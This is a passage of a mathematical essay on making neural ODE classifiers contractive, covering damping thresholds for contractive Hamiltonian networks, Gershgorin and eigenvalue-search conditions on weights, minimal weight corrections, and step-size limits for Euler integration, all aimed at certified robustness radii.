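δ·(J − γI)Pδ = −γ(p₁δ₁² + p₂δ₂²) − (p₂ − p₁)δ₁δ₂

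The damping makes the first part negative. The second part comes from the circulation and can have either sign. It disappears if p₁ = p₂, when the curves of constant energy are circles and going round them is a rotation. If the curvatures differ, the curves are ellipses, and a point travelling round an ellipse moves away from the centre for part of each lap. The damping has to outweigh that outward motion at every point. By the usual test for a quadratic form, the total is negative for every δ if 4γ²p₁p₂ > (p₂ − p₁)². The worst case has one curvature at c₁ and the other at c₂, which gives

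γ > (c₂ − c₁) / (2√(c₁c₂))

The theorem's condition reduces to the same threshold when ‖J‖ = 1 and ε is close to zero.

For example, if c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4, the threshold is 0.75. If γ is 0.5 and the weights are constant, every trajectory still converges to the energy minimum, because the energy keeps falling until it gets there. But the distance between two trajectories can temporarily grow at a rate of up to 0.43. Damping above the threshold prevents this growth.

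A short calculation extends the argument to any dimension. Write P = βI + X, where β = (c₁ + c₂)/2 is the middle of the range and X has a norm of at most αβ. The term βJ contributes nothing to δ·(J − γI)Pδ, and −γβI contributes −γβ‖δ‖². Because Jδ is at right angles to δ, the length of (J − γI)ᵀδ is at most √(γ² + ‖J‖²) times that of δ. The remaining term, which contains X, is therefore at most αβ√(γ² + ‖J‖²)‖δ‖². So distances shrink at a rate of at least

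ρ = β(γ − α√(γ² + ‖J‖²))

This rate is positive exactly when γ is above the threshold. In two dimensions, no better rate can be derived from c₁, c₂ and ‖J‖ alone. For c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4 and γ = 1, the rate is 0.379.

The calculation also shows that any positive damping γ would be enough for contraction if J were zero. The equation would then be gradient descent on H, contracting at rate γc₁. But the state could only move straight downhill, whereas the circulation from J also lets it move sideways along the energy surface.

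### The published proof, and what its ε measures

Zakwan and colleagues instead use a linear matrix inequality, which is a condition that a matrix depending linearly on some unknowns has no positive eigenvalue. They rely on *On contraction of time-varying port-Hamiltonian systems* (Barabanov, Ortega and Pyrkin, 2019), which gives conditions for contraction in this form so that a computer can check them efficiently. For the CH-NODE, a solution to the inequality can be written down, so no computer is needed.

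Let F = J − γI and set ν = γ/(γ² + ‖J‖²). With this choice, some algebra turns the condition on γ into

ν²(γ² + ‖J‖²) − 2νγ + α² + ε ≤ 0

No eigenvalue of JJᵀ exceeds ‖J‖², and J + Jᵀ = 0, so the inequality between numbers implies one between matrices:

νF + νFᵀ + (α² + ε)I + ν²FFᵀ ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. The term ν²FFᵀ is quadratic in ν. A standard identity, the Schur complement, replaces it with an extra row and column of blocks, and the result is the linear matrix inequality that Barabanov and colleagues' proposition requires. In describing that proposition, Jiang and colleagues note that it needs both bounds on the Hessian and a limit on the interconnection matrix J relative to the damping. The threshold for γ contains all three.

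Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs neither the upper bound on the Hessian nor the limit on J. They study power grids, modelled as port-Hamiltonian systems with a constant damping matrix and a strictly convex energy. They treat all states on the same circulation curve as one point and prove that the distance between such curves shrinks, so the energies of any two trajectories converge. This suits a grid, whose generators settle into a common cycle, but it would not certify a classifier, because two states on the same curve can be far apart and get different labels.

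The damping theorem ends by wrongly calling ε the contraction rate. Doubling H doubles the speed of the flow, and so the rate, but it doesn't change α or the range of ε that the theorem permits. For example, when K and L are zero, κ = 0.1, ‖J‖ = 1 and γ = 1, α is 0 and the theorem permits ε = 0.5. The equation is then dx/dt = 0.1(J − I)x. If JJᵀ = I, the flow only rotates the state and shrinks every distance at rate 0.1, a fifth of the supposed rate. The same researchers' poster, *On Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, states the theorem without this claim, saying only that the flow is contractive.

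A correct rate appears in their second theorem, which bounds the sensitivity of the final state to an earlier one. With ρ kept for the rate at which distances shrink, the bound is

‖∂x(T)/∂x(T − t)‖ ≤ e^(−ρt), with ρ = εβ(γ² + ‖J‖²)/(2γ)

(The paper writes the exponent of this bound as −ρt/2, where its ρ is twice the one used here.) The bound has no overshoot constant, and with t = T it can be used directly in the formula for the certified radius.

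For a given γ, the best rate comes from the largest permitted ε, which is γ²/(γ² + ‖J‖²) − α². In the example with c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4 and γ = 1, ε is 0.14 and the rate ρ is 0.35, compared with 0.379 from the direct calculation. The theorem's rate is always at least half the direct rate and never exceeds it. In the κ = 0.1 example, it is 0.05, exactly half the direct rate.

### The guaranteed rate for the digit classifier

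For their experiment on handwritten digits, Zakwan and colleagues set κ = 4×10⁻⁴ and L = 0. They chose L = 0 so that the CH-NODE had about as many trainable parameters as the networks they compared it with. The activation was tanh, ‖J‖ was 1, and the deepest version had 12 layers with a step of 0.1, so T = 1.2. The paper does not give the norms of the trained weights or the final value of γ, but the rate can be calculated by assuming values for them.

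Suppose the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK is 1. Then c₁ = 0.0004 and c₂ = 1.0004, so the curvature can vary by a factor of about 2,500 and contraction requires γ above about 25. The threshold is roughly ‖K‖/(2√κ), so it would be about 50 if ‖K‖ were 2. The table shows the contraction rate that the direct formula guarantees for different amounts of damping. A negative rate means distances may grow.

| Damping γ | Guaranteed rate ρ | Lipschitz bound of the flow at T = 1.2 |
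|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 1.82 |
| 1 | −0.207 | 1.28 |
| 5 | −0.048 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.98 |
| 1,445 | 0.578 | 0.50 |

When γ is 50, twice the threshold, the flow is guaranteed to shrink distances by only 2%. The second theorem gives almost the same rate, 0.015, with ε = 0.0012. In the earlier worked example, a factor of 0.98 would raise the certified radius from 0.141 (without contraction) to 0.144, provided the margin does not also shrink.

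So a CH-NODE can satisfy the theorem and still have a very weak certified contraction. Crossing the threshold also changes the Lipschitz bound little. With γ = 5 the flow is not guaranteed to contract, but its bound is only 8% larger than with γ = 50. Zakwan and colleagues found the CH-NODE much more accurate on noisy digits than a ResNet, but a guaranteed shrinkage of 2% is unlikely to explain the difference.

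The rate is low because of κ. When tanh saturates, the matrix K adds almost no curvature, and with L = 0 only κ is left. The guaranteed rate is then roughly

γκ − (c₂ − c₁)/(4γ)

which for γ = 50 is 0.02 − 0.005. Elsewhere the flow may contract much faster. In directions where the curvature is close to 1, differences can shrink at a rate of about 50, but the certificate can't use this because it has to cover the slowest direction in the worst state.

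Each of the obvious remedies has a drawback. A much larger γ makes the fast directions too fast for explicit Euler steps of 0.1, a problem that already arises at γ = 50 (see "Whether the guarantee survives numerical integration"). A larger κ lowers the γ needed for contraction and raises the contraction rate. With κ = 0.1, contraction requires only γ > 1.5, and γ = 3 gives a rate of 0.22. But the term κ(J − γI)x circulates the state and shrinks all differences at the same rate γκ, and uniform shrinking leaves the certified radius unchanged. Training L instead would allow different curvatures in different directions, but c₁ rises only if LᵀL has no eigenvalue near zero, and c₂ rises with c₁.

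### Updating the damping during training

The threshold depends on K and L, which change at every training step. Zakwan and colleagues therefore recompute γ as they go. Each iteration has the following steps:

1. Run the training images through the network with the current weights and γ, and compute the loss.
2. Update the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Compute c₁ and c₂ for the new weights, and choose a new γ and ε that satisfy the theorem.

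Suppose γ is 26 in the digit setting and an update raises ‖K‖ from 1 to 1.1. The threshold rises from 25.0 to 27.5, so the flow may stop contracting until γ rises too. Since c₁ and c₂ are extremes over the whole interval, one layer with large weights raises the damping in every layer.

The theorem holds for any weights, trained or not. One can therefore stop training after any complete iteration and have a contracting differential equation, even if the classifier is still inaccurate. Methods that add a penalty to the loss don't have this property, because a penalty only discourages violations. The CH-NODE also leaves K, b and L unconstrained, so standard optimisers work without modification.

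The procedure may not converge, because changing γ changes what the network computes, so the third step can undo some of the progress made in the second. Zakwan and colleagues have no proof that it converges, but they report that it always did in their experiments. If an implementation underestimates c₂, for instance by stopping the power method too early, γ may end up too small.

### Gradients that cannot explode but may vanish

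Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights in every layer. Backpropagation computes this by carrying the gradient of the loss backwards from time T. To reach time T − t, it multiplies that gradient by the transpose of ∂x(T)/∂x(T − t). Galimberti and colleagues call this derivative the backward sensitivity matrix. Gradients explode when the matrix's norm is very large, which makes training unstable, and vanish when the norm is very small, which stalls training before it reaches a minimum.

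The same matrix describes how a small change to the state at time T − t evolves, so a bound on perturbations also bounds gradients. In a CH-NODE that satisfies the theorem, the matrix's norm is at most e^(−ρt), which is below 1 for every t > 0. The gradients with respect to the hidden states therefore cannot explode, whatever the network's depth or weights.

Without damping, by contrast, Galimberti and colleagues prove that the model's sensitivity matrix M satisfies MᵀJM = J when J is constant. Taking norms gives ‖J‖ ≤ ‖M‖²‖J‖, so the norm of M is at least 1 and the gradients cannot vanish. But this bound also means that the flow fails to shrink some small perturbation. Contraction requires the norm to be below 1, so no flow can have both guarantees.

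Galimberti and colleagues also bound ‖M‖ from above by √n · e^(QT), where Q = S√n ‖K‖²‖J‖ and n is the state dimension. For n = 100, T = 1.2 and S = ‖K‖ = ‖J‖ = 1, this bound is about 1.6 million. The logarithmic norm gives a bound of 1.82 for the same network.

The CH-NODE has no useful lower bound on its gradients. A flow with a guaranteed contraction rate of 5 over T = 2 shrinks the gradients at its earliest states to less than 1/20,000 of their size at the end. The weak guarantee at γ = 50 in the digit setting has an advantage here, because it allows some gradients to pass through almost undiminished.

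To test the bound, Zakwan and colleagues trained a 16-layer CH-NODE on the two-dimensional "Double circles" toy dataset. They used κ = 0.04, L = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁹, and recorded the norms of the sensitivity matrices at every training iteration. All the norms lay between 0.3214 and 1, so the gradients neither exploded nor vanished. The network classified 99.12% of the test points correctly.

The step size in this test was 6.25×10⁻⁴, so all 16 layers together covered a time of only 0.01. A final norm of 0.3214 means that every small difference shrank by at least 7% per layer on average. With ε = 10⁻⁹ the theorem guarantees practically no shrinkage, so the real contraction was much stronger than the certified one, at least along the training trajectories. The test is also an easy one for vanishing gradients, since 16 layers is not very deep and a longer run at the same rate would have reduced the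 norms much further.

Damped oscillators present the same dilemma in a different task. Munigety (2026), in *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, trained networks of 20 coupled oscillators to recall a bit from several time steps earlier. Strong damping made the gradient from that earlier step decay too much to be useful for training, while weak damping made the motion chaotic and the gradients explode. The boundary was at a damping of about 0.121, and learned damping values settled around it, with averages between 0.07 and 0.23. Training the oscillators improved recall over short delays, but beyond about 11 steps, leaving them fixed and training only the output layer worked better. These oscillators have friction only on their velocities and receive input throughout the run, so the numbers do not apply to the CH-NODE.

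### The cost of a single energy bowl

Since κ is positive, the energy of a CH-NODE is strictly convex and has a single minimum at any moment. If the weights are constant, every image's trajectory moves towards that minimum. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that forcing all states towards one equilibrium crowds the features of different classes together and shrinks the margins between them.

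In their 2025 paper, Zakwan and colleagues answer that T is finite and the contraction rate is adjustable, so training can stop the trajectories well before they merge. The digit calculation supports this, since at γ = 50 differences along the slowest directions need to shrink by only about 2%, which leaves plenty of room to keep a 3 apart from an 8. The objection becomes serious for strong guarantees, because they require a high contraction rate, which also shrinks the differences between classes.

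Giving each class its own energy minimum would avoid the crowding, but such a flow cannot contract everywhere, since two trajectories that settle in different minima do not converge to each other. In their models of physical systems, Betteti and colleagues allow the energy to have many minima and certify that a trajectory stays within the basin around one of them. At each point on the edge of the basin, they divide the rate at which damping removes energy by the fastest rate at which an input of size 1 could add it. The smallest of these ratios is the largest input size that provably cannot push the state out. For a classifier, such a guarantee would hold only for images whose states start inside a certified basin.

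The CH-NODE is also awkward to scale. K is a square matrix as wide as the state, so for a state the size of a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers), an unstructured K has about 9.4 million entries in each layer. Convolutions would need far fewer, but Zakwan and colleagues say that extending the Hamiltonian construction to convolutional neural ODEs is not straightforward. Their 2025 paper drops the energy function and works directly on the weights of a convolutional neural ODE.

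## Enforcing contraction through the weights

The CH-NODE contracts because its equation has a special form. Many neural ODE classifiers use a plainer field, a single layer of neurons:

dx/dt = σ(Ax + b)

Here A is a square weight matrix, b is a bias vector and σ is the activation function, applied to each entry. This form alone does not prevent trajectories from separating, so any contraction has to come from the weights.

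### The worst case over all slopes

The Jacobian of this field is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the activation function at the current state. Each slope lies between m and S. The slopes change as the state moves, so a bound for all trajectories has to cover every possible D. The worst-case growth rate is

δ = the maximum of μ₂(DA) over all diagonal D with entries in [m, S]

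This δ is a rate, unrelated to the perturbations written δ earlier. If δ is negative, the flow contracts at rate ρ = −δ. If δ is positive, distances grow by a factor of at most e^(δT). Dividing σ by S and multiplying A by S makes the upper slope 1, so S = 1 in the examples below.

A negative logarithmic norm for A does not guarantee that the flow contracts. Guglielmi and colleagues give the example of a matrix A with rows (−2, 1) and (2, −3). Its logarithmic norm is −0.92, so the flow would contract at that rate if every slope were 1. At a state where the first neuron has slope 0.1 and the second has slope 1, DA has rows (−0.2, 0.1) and (2, −3) and logarithmic norm +0.15. If two states near this one differ by a small multiple of (3, 1), their difference changes at a rate of (−0.5, 3) times that multiple, so it gets longer. The low slope reduces the damping of the first coordinate from 2 to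 0.2, but that coordinate still drives the second with coefficient 2.

For this matrix, the flow is non-expansive only if the lowest slope m is at least 10 − 4√6, or about 0.202. (The paper attributes this threshold to the slopes (1, m), but it belongs to (m, 1). The threshold for (1, m) is about 0.05.)

The logarithmic norm of A alone is a poor predictor of the threshold. Let A have −1 in both diagonal entries and k and −k off the diagonal. Its logarithmic norm is −1 for every k, because the off-diagonal part is a pure rotation. But unequal activation slopes turn some of the rotation into stretching, much as unequal curvatures do in the CH-NODE. The flow needs m ≥ 0.17 when k = 1. When k = 10 it needs m ≥ 0.82, which makes the activation function almost linear.

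If slopes can reach zero, as they do for ReLU, the worst case is expansive unless A is diagonal. Suppose only neuron i is active, with slope 1, and let a_i be the i-th row of A. Then μ₂(DA) = (a_ii + ‖a_i‖)/2, which is positive whenever the row has a nonzero entry off the diagonal. For this reason, Guglielmi and colleagues, as well as Zakwan and colleagues in their 2025 paper, use smoothed leaky versions of ReLU, with slopes from 0.1 to 1.

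Ordinary training does not constrain δ. In *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier with this field, T = 1 and an output matrix of norm 1, and found δ ≈ 4.65. The bound on the flow's Lipschitz constant is therefore about 104.6, and the bound for the whole network is 104.6‖A₁‖, where A₁ is the input layer's matrix. If ‖A₁‖ were 2, a margin of 0.6 would certify a radius of only 0.002, compared with 0.212 for a non-expansive flow.

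### A condition on rows and columns

Zakwan and colleagues use Gershgorin's circle theorem to avoid searching over D. The theorem implies that each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row.

The symmetric part of DA has diagonal entries d_i a_ii and off-diagonal entries (d_i a_ij + d_j a_ji)/2. To put all its eigenvalues at or below −ρ, it is enough that for every i

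d_i a_ii + ½ Σ_(j≠i) |d_i a_ij + d_j a_ji| ≤ −ρ

The diagonal entry a_ii must be negative. The left side is then at most what one gets by giving the diagonal term the lowest slope, m, and the other terms the highest, S. So the flow contracts at rate ρ if

m|a_ii| ≥ ρ + (S/2) Σ_(j≠i) (|a_ij| + |a_ji|)

for every i. (The published condition has ρ/2 in place of ρ because of the missing factor of two, so the paper's main setting, ρ = 2, guarantees a rate of 1 and the flow bound of 0.905 calculated earlier.)

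This test takes little computation but is strict. It combines the lowest slope for a neuron's own damping with the highest slope for all its couplings, and it assumes the couplings never cancel. In the 2×2 example, the off-diagonal entries are 1 and 2, so with slopes in [0.1, 1] both diagonal entries would have to be −15 or lower for a non-expansive flow. For the original matrix, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.3 on the growth rate, while the true worst case is 0.15.

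A convolutional layer is also multiplication by a matrix, but one with thousands of rows, in which the same few filter weights recur. Zakwan and colleagues therefore state the condition for the filters. With 3 by 3 filters that preserve the image size, every diagonal entry belonging to a channel equals the centre weight of the filter from that channel to itself. The absolute values in a row add up to at most the total for all filters entering the channel, and those in a column to at most the total for all filters leaving it. If c is the centre weight, which must be negative, the condition for each channel is

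m|c| ≥ ρ + (S/2)(sum of |other weights| entering + sum of |other weights| leaving)

The size of the image does not matter. In their digit network, which has eight channels, each of the two sums contains 71 weights. For ρ = 1, c would have to be −10 even if all the other weights were zero. If the other weights had an average magnitude of 0.01, c would have to be about −17.

One of the two ways to use the condition in training is to add a penalty to the loss, as Zakwan and colleagues do in their experiments. The penalty equals the amount by which each channel violates the condition, and is zero where the condition holds. It rises much more steeply when c is positive, which pushes c below zero early in training. But the classification loss also affects the weights, and training can end with both losses small but the condition still violated. Zakwan and colleagues do not report whether their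 final weights satisfy it.

One pass over the finished weights would be enough to check the condition, and even a failed check gives a usable bound. Provided the diagonal entries are negative, the smallest value of m|a_ii| − (S/2) Σ_(j≠i) (|a_ij| + |a_ji|) over all i is a valid contraction rate, or, if it is negative, its absolute value is an upper bound on the growth rate.

For networks without this simple form, the paper also has a penalty on the Jacobian itself. The penalty applies only to violations at states that training images pass through, so removing them all would still not give a bound for all states.

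The other way is to build the condition into the weights. One trains the off-diagonal entries freely and sets each diagonal entry to

a_ii = −(2ρ + S Σ_(j≠i) (|a_ij| + |a_ji|) + τ)/(2m)

with some τ > 0. Every choice of the free weights then gives a contracting flow, with no penalty and no check. Zakwan and colleagues describe this as a shift of the diagonal, but the original diagonal entry cancels out, so training has no say in it except through the couplings. With m = 0.1, each diagonal entry is at least ten times the average of its row and column sums. Every coordinate then mostly decays by itself, with little mixing between coordinates, and decay that is nearly uniform adds nothing to the certified radius.

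### Searching for the worst slopes

Guglielmi and colleagues try to compute the worst case itself. Their method has two nested levels. At the inner level, they fix the lowest slope m and search for the D that maximises μ₂(DA). Let x be the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, and let z = Ax. Raising the slope d_i changes that eigenvalue at the rate x_i z_i. So the algorithm raises the slopes where this product is positive and lowers those where it is negative, until each slope reaches a limit or its product is zero.

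In the 2×2 example with slopes (0.1, 1), x points along (3, 1) and z along (−5, 3). The product of their first entries is negative and that of their second entries is positive, which confirms that the first slope belongs at its minimum and the second at its maximum.

The outer level uses Newton's method to adjust m until the worst case is zero, which takes about five rounds on average. The result, m*, is the lowest slope for which the flow is non-expansive. If m* is at most 0.1, the lowest slope of the activation function, the network meets the non-expansiveness condition. Otherwise the algorithm subtracts a small multiple of the identity from A and recomputes m*. It repeats this procedure after every step of gradient descent.

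The worst slopes generically sit at the extremes, m or 1. Guglielmi and colleagues prove this from the derivative: if a slope lay strictly between its limits and x_i z_i were not zero, raising or lowering the slope slightly would increase the eigenvalue. A shorter argument needs no exception. For a fixed direction v, the quantity v·DAv is linear in the slopes, so its maximum over all directions is a convex function of the slopes. A convex function on a box always reaches its maximum at a corner. Trying every corner would therefore find the exact worst case, but a state of 64 numbers gives 2⁶⁴ corners, about 1.8×10¹⁹.

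The gradient search can stop at a corner that does not give the largest growth rate. In a 3×3 example with m = 0.2, Guglielmi and colleagues found three local maxima, with growth rates of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. A search that ended at the lowest would give a flow bound of 2.28 at T = 1 instead of the correct 3.14, and the resulting radius would be 1.38 times too large. A local optimiser gives only a lower bound on the worst-case growth rate, but a certificate needs an upper bound. The value of 4.65 for the unconstrained digit classifier comes from the same method, so it may also be too low.

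For weights that vary with time, the algorithm tracks the worst corner over time and searches again when that corner stops being a local maximum. It then integrates the growth rate numerically to bound the amplification. In one example the bound was 2.61 with m = 0.1 and 0.87 with m = 0.5. A strict certificate would also have to bound the error from the numerical integration.

### An upper bound that stays valid if the search stops early

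A sound bound on δ follows from the matrix inequalities that Gokhale and colleagues use for activation functions with bounded slopes. The bound replaces the maximum over D with a minimum over another diagonal matrix, Q, with positive entries q_i.

For a unit vector v, let z = Av. The growth rate in the direction v is the sum of the terms d_i v_i z_i. Since d_i lies between m and 1, each term is at most

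½(1 + m) v_i z_i + ½(1 − m)|v_i z_i|

The absolute value is awkward, but for any q_i > 0

(1 − m)|v_i z_i| ≤ ½(v_i²/q_i + (1 − m)² q_i z_i²)

because the difference between the two sides is half a perfect square. Adding up the terms gives

δ ≤ ½ × the largest eigenvalue of [½(1 + m)(A + Aᵀ) + ½Q⁻¹ + ½(1 − m)²AᵀQA]

Every Q gives a valid bound, so a poor search for Q weakens the certificate without invalidating it. In the 2×2 example, Q with entries 2/3 and 10/27 gives 0.15, the true worst case. For larger matrices, even the best Q may give a bound that doesn't match the true worst case.

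If all the q_i are equal, the best choice gives a formula that needs no search at all:

δ ≤ ½(1 + m) μ₂(A) + ½(1 − m)‖A‖

For the 2×2 matrix this is 1.35, slightly worse than Gershgorin's 1.3. Gershgorin is worse for large dense matrices, where sums of absolute values grow much faster than the spectral norm. For a 64×64 matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation 1/8, Gershgorin gives a growth rate of about 7 and the norm formula gives about 1.7. The true worst case is at least about 1.4, the growth rate when all slopes are 1.

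Guglielmi and colleagues give a related guarantee that m* is at most 1 − |μ₂(A)|/‖A‖ for a contracting A. In the 2×2 example, it certifies only slopes above 0.78, although 0.202 is enough. They use it only as a starting point for the outer search.

### The smallest change to the weights

Subtracting a multiple of the identity damps every coordinate, including those that were not causing growth. In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) seek a smaller correction. Given a trained matrix A and a target rate δ below its worst-case growth rate, they look for the matrix Δ with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) such that A + Δ has worst-case growth rate δ.

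The 2×2 example illustrates how much the choice of correction matters. Each of these matrices makes the flow non-expansive for slopes in [0.1, 1]:

| Correction | First row | Second row | Frobenius norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal set by the Gershgorin condition | (−15, 1) | (2, −15) | 17.7 |
| Multiple of the identity | (−2.86, 1) | (2, −3.86) | 1.21 |
| Smallest change | (−2.17, 0.96) | (1.55, −3.12) | 0.50 |

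The smallest change mostly weakens the coupling of 2, through which the first coordinate drives the second.

The algorithm again has two levels. For a fixed size of Δ, the inner level searches for the direction of Δ that best reduces the eigenvalues above δ. The outer level increases the size until no eigenvalues remain above δ. The worst slopes depend on Δ, so the algorithm must update D repeatedly. To save time, it sets each slope to 1 or m according to the sign of x_i z_i and repeats this until D stops changing, up to 20 times. It returns to the full gradient search only if this fails.

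For a one-layer field, there is only one closest matrix, although De Marinis and colleagues call the problem non-convex and warn that there may be several. The growth rate v·D(A + Δ)v is linear in Δ for every v and D, so the set of all Δ whose worst case is at most δ is convex, and a convex set has a single point closest to the origin. The search for the worst D is non-convex and can still stop at a local maximum. In one of their illustrations, two patterns of slopes were both local maxima for a while, and the update kept the old pattern until it was no longer a local maximum.

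De Marinis and colleagues deliberately choose a moderate positive δ, because requiring contraction can cost too much accuracy. They select its value by cross-validation. Their procedure for digits has three stages:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way and record ‖A₁‖, the norm of the input layer.
2. Replace A with the corrected matrix and freeze it.
3. Train the other parameters again, holding ‖A₁‖ at its recorded value and the norm of the output layer at 1.

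With T = 1, the bound for the whole network is then

L ≤ e^δ ‖A₁‖

For colour images, the input stage has three convolutional layers, and the product of their norms replaces ‖A₁‖. The bound holds for the scores before the softmax, so it directly gives a certified radius. With ‖A₁‖ = 2 and a margin of 0.6, the radius is 0.212 for δ = 0 and 0.129 for the expansive flow with δ = 0.5. The expansive flow would need a margin about 1.65 times as large to certify the same radius, and whether it has one depends on the data.

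The second training run doubles the total time. Computing the correction takes a few seconds for a 64×64 matrix and several minutes for a 1000×1000 one. Since A stays frozen afterwards, this computation happens only once, whereas the identity shift of Guglielmi and colleagues requires a new search after every training step.

De Marinis, Murari and colleagues bound the effect of the correction on the network's output. Before any retraining, the scores for a given image change by at most

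M‖Δ‖(e^δ − 1)/δ

where M is the greatest length that the hidden state reaches on its original trajectory and ‖Δ‖ is the spectral norm. A small correction therefore does limited damage. They also prove that neural ODE classifiers of this type can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if one constrains only the flow or only the norms of the outer layers. Constraining the flow alone achieves little, since the outer layers can undo it by scaling the scores back up. With both constraints the network has a fixed Lipschitz bound, and one with L ≤ 5 cannot closely approximate the function 10x.

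### A field that never expands

A small change to the equation removes the need for any search:

dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b)

The Jacobian is now −AᵀDA. For any vector v, the growth rate is

v·(−AᵀDA)v = −Σ d_i (Av)_i²

which is at most zero as long as no slope is negative. The flow is therefore non-expansive for every A and b, even with ReLU or tanh. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, derive the field as gradient descent on a convex function, the sum of γ((Ax + b)_i) over all i, where γ is a function whose derivative is σ. It is also what remains of the CH-NODE if one removes the circulation and the quadratic part of the energy and sets the damping to 1.

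If every slope is at least m, the flow contracts at rate m times the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA. In the 2×2 example, that eigenvalue is 0.94, so m = 0.1 gives a rate of 0.094. If Av = 0 for some direction v, differences in that direction never shrink, so the guaranteed rate is zero.

The Jacobian is always symmetric, so at any moment the flow can squeeze space along perpendicular axes but cannot rotate it. Time-varying weights loosen this restriction, because squeezing along one set of axes and then another can produce a net rotation.

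Celledoni and colleagues allow the network more freedom by alternating the contracting field with one that may expand. If the contracting field has rate μ and runs for time t, and the other has Lipschitz constant K and runs for time s, together they multiply distances by at most e^(Ks − μt), so the combination is non-expansive if Ks ≤ μt. With orthogonal weight matrices and activation slopes between 0.5 and 1, the expanding field may run for up to half as long as the contracting one.

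On a toy problem of classifying points in the plane, networks that used only the contracting field were almost as accurate as networks that alternated the two fields, but they had to move the points for much longer. Over 100 training runs of each design, the purely contracting networks reached a median accuracy of 97.3% with a median total flow time of 19.8, while the alternating networks reached 98% with a total time of 1.84.

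### Weights that need no constraint

The field −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) is an unconstrained parametrisation: an optimiser can choose any A and b, and the guarantee always holds. Others allow a wider range of fields. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, prove that a Lipschitz field f is non-expansive in ℓ∞ exactly when one can write it as

f(x) = −cx + φ(x)

where the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of φ is at most c. The same holds in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, the logarithmic norm of a matrix is the largest value, over its rows, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the others. The ordinary norm differs only in taking the absolute value of the diagonal entry as well. Adding a large enough multiple of x to f makes every diagonal entry of the Jacobian non-negative, and then the two numbers agree.

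To train such a field, one takes any neural network as φ, bounds its Lipschitz constant by multiplying the norms of its layers, and sets c to that bound. Adding ρ to c makes the field contract at rate ρ. In these norms, the bound requires only row or column sums, so it takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

The construction is also valid in ℓ2, but there it misses some non-expansive fields. For example, a pure rotation at unit speed preserves every ℓ2 distance, but adding cx gives a map with Lipschitz constant √(c² + 1), which is always greater than c. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞ the construction covers every non-expansive field, but these fields are less varied. Kuang and Lin show that a two-dimensional linear system with eigenvalues α ± βi qualifies, in some weighted version of these norms, only if it decays faster than it rotates, meaning |β| < −α. Their experiments fitted a flow in the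 plane and a model of opinions in a four-node network, so the method's value for image classifiers is still unknown.

Gokhale and colleagues parametrise the weights of a field with a similar decay term, dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + u), where u is a constant input. The −x keeps the flow contracting even where all the activation slopes are zero, so σ can be ReLU. They also use the fact that common activation functions never decrease. With a single neuron, slopes between 0 and 1 allow any weight W below 1, including −50, whereas a condition that also covered slopes down to −1 would require |W| < 1. Their parametrisation reaches every weight matrix that satisfies their matrix inequality, and they use it for image classifiers that compute the label from the state where the flow settles.

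*Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) treats a broader family, NodeRENs, and proves that every choice of its free parameters gives a contracting equation. Both this construction and that of Gokhale and colleagues measure distance with a weight matrix P that may differ from the identity, so their certificates need an overshoot constant, the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

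### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Guarantee for the differential equation | Extra computation | Restriction on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershgorin penalty | None until the final weights pass the check | Sums of absolute weights | Encourages small couplings |
| Gershgorin diagonal | Contracting for all free weights | Sums of absolute weights | Couplings fix a large negative diagonal |
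| Eigenvalue search with identity shift | Only if the search finds the worst slopes | Repeated eigenvector calculations at every training step | Damps all coordinates equally |
| Minimal perturbation | Growth rate δ, only if the search finds the worst slopes | One correction and a second training run | A stays frozen after the correction |
| −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) | Non-expansive for all A and b | None | Symmetric Jacobian |
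| −cx + φ(x) | Non-expansive in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | Row or column sums | Rotation no faster than decay |

For an ℓ2 certificate, the field −Aᵀσ(Ax + b) is the simplest choice, since its guarantee requires no extra computation and doesn't depend on a search succeeding. The minimal perturbation changes a trained network much less and still lets it rotate the state. Its certificate becomes sound if one computes the upper bound with Q once, on the final weights, and uses that bound in place of the target δ.

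## Whether the guarantee survives numerical integration

The contraction bounds above hold for exact solutions, but a deployed classifier's certificate must hold for the map the computer evaluates. If the step size is fixed, one can prove directly that the solver's steps do not increase distances. If the solver chooses its own step sizes, one must bound its error and subtract the effect from the margin.

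### Explicit Euler contracts only for small steps

Suppose two states x and x̃ enter the same explicit Euler layer, and let δ be the difference between them. The layer turns δ into δ + h(f(x̃, t) − f(x, t)), which has squared length

‖δ‖² + 2h δ·(f(x̃, t) − f(x, t)) + h²‖f(x̃, t) − f(x, t)‖²

Contraction makes the middle term at most −2hρ‖δ‖². If ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of f in the state, the last term is at most h²ℓ²‖δ‖². One step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most

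1 − 2hρ + h²ℓ²

which is below 1 whenever h < 2ρ/ℓ². Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2021), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows*, prove this for the distance to an equilibrium. Baheri (2026), in *Wasserstein Stability of Contracting Flows*, states it for any pair of states, which is the form a certificate needs.

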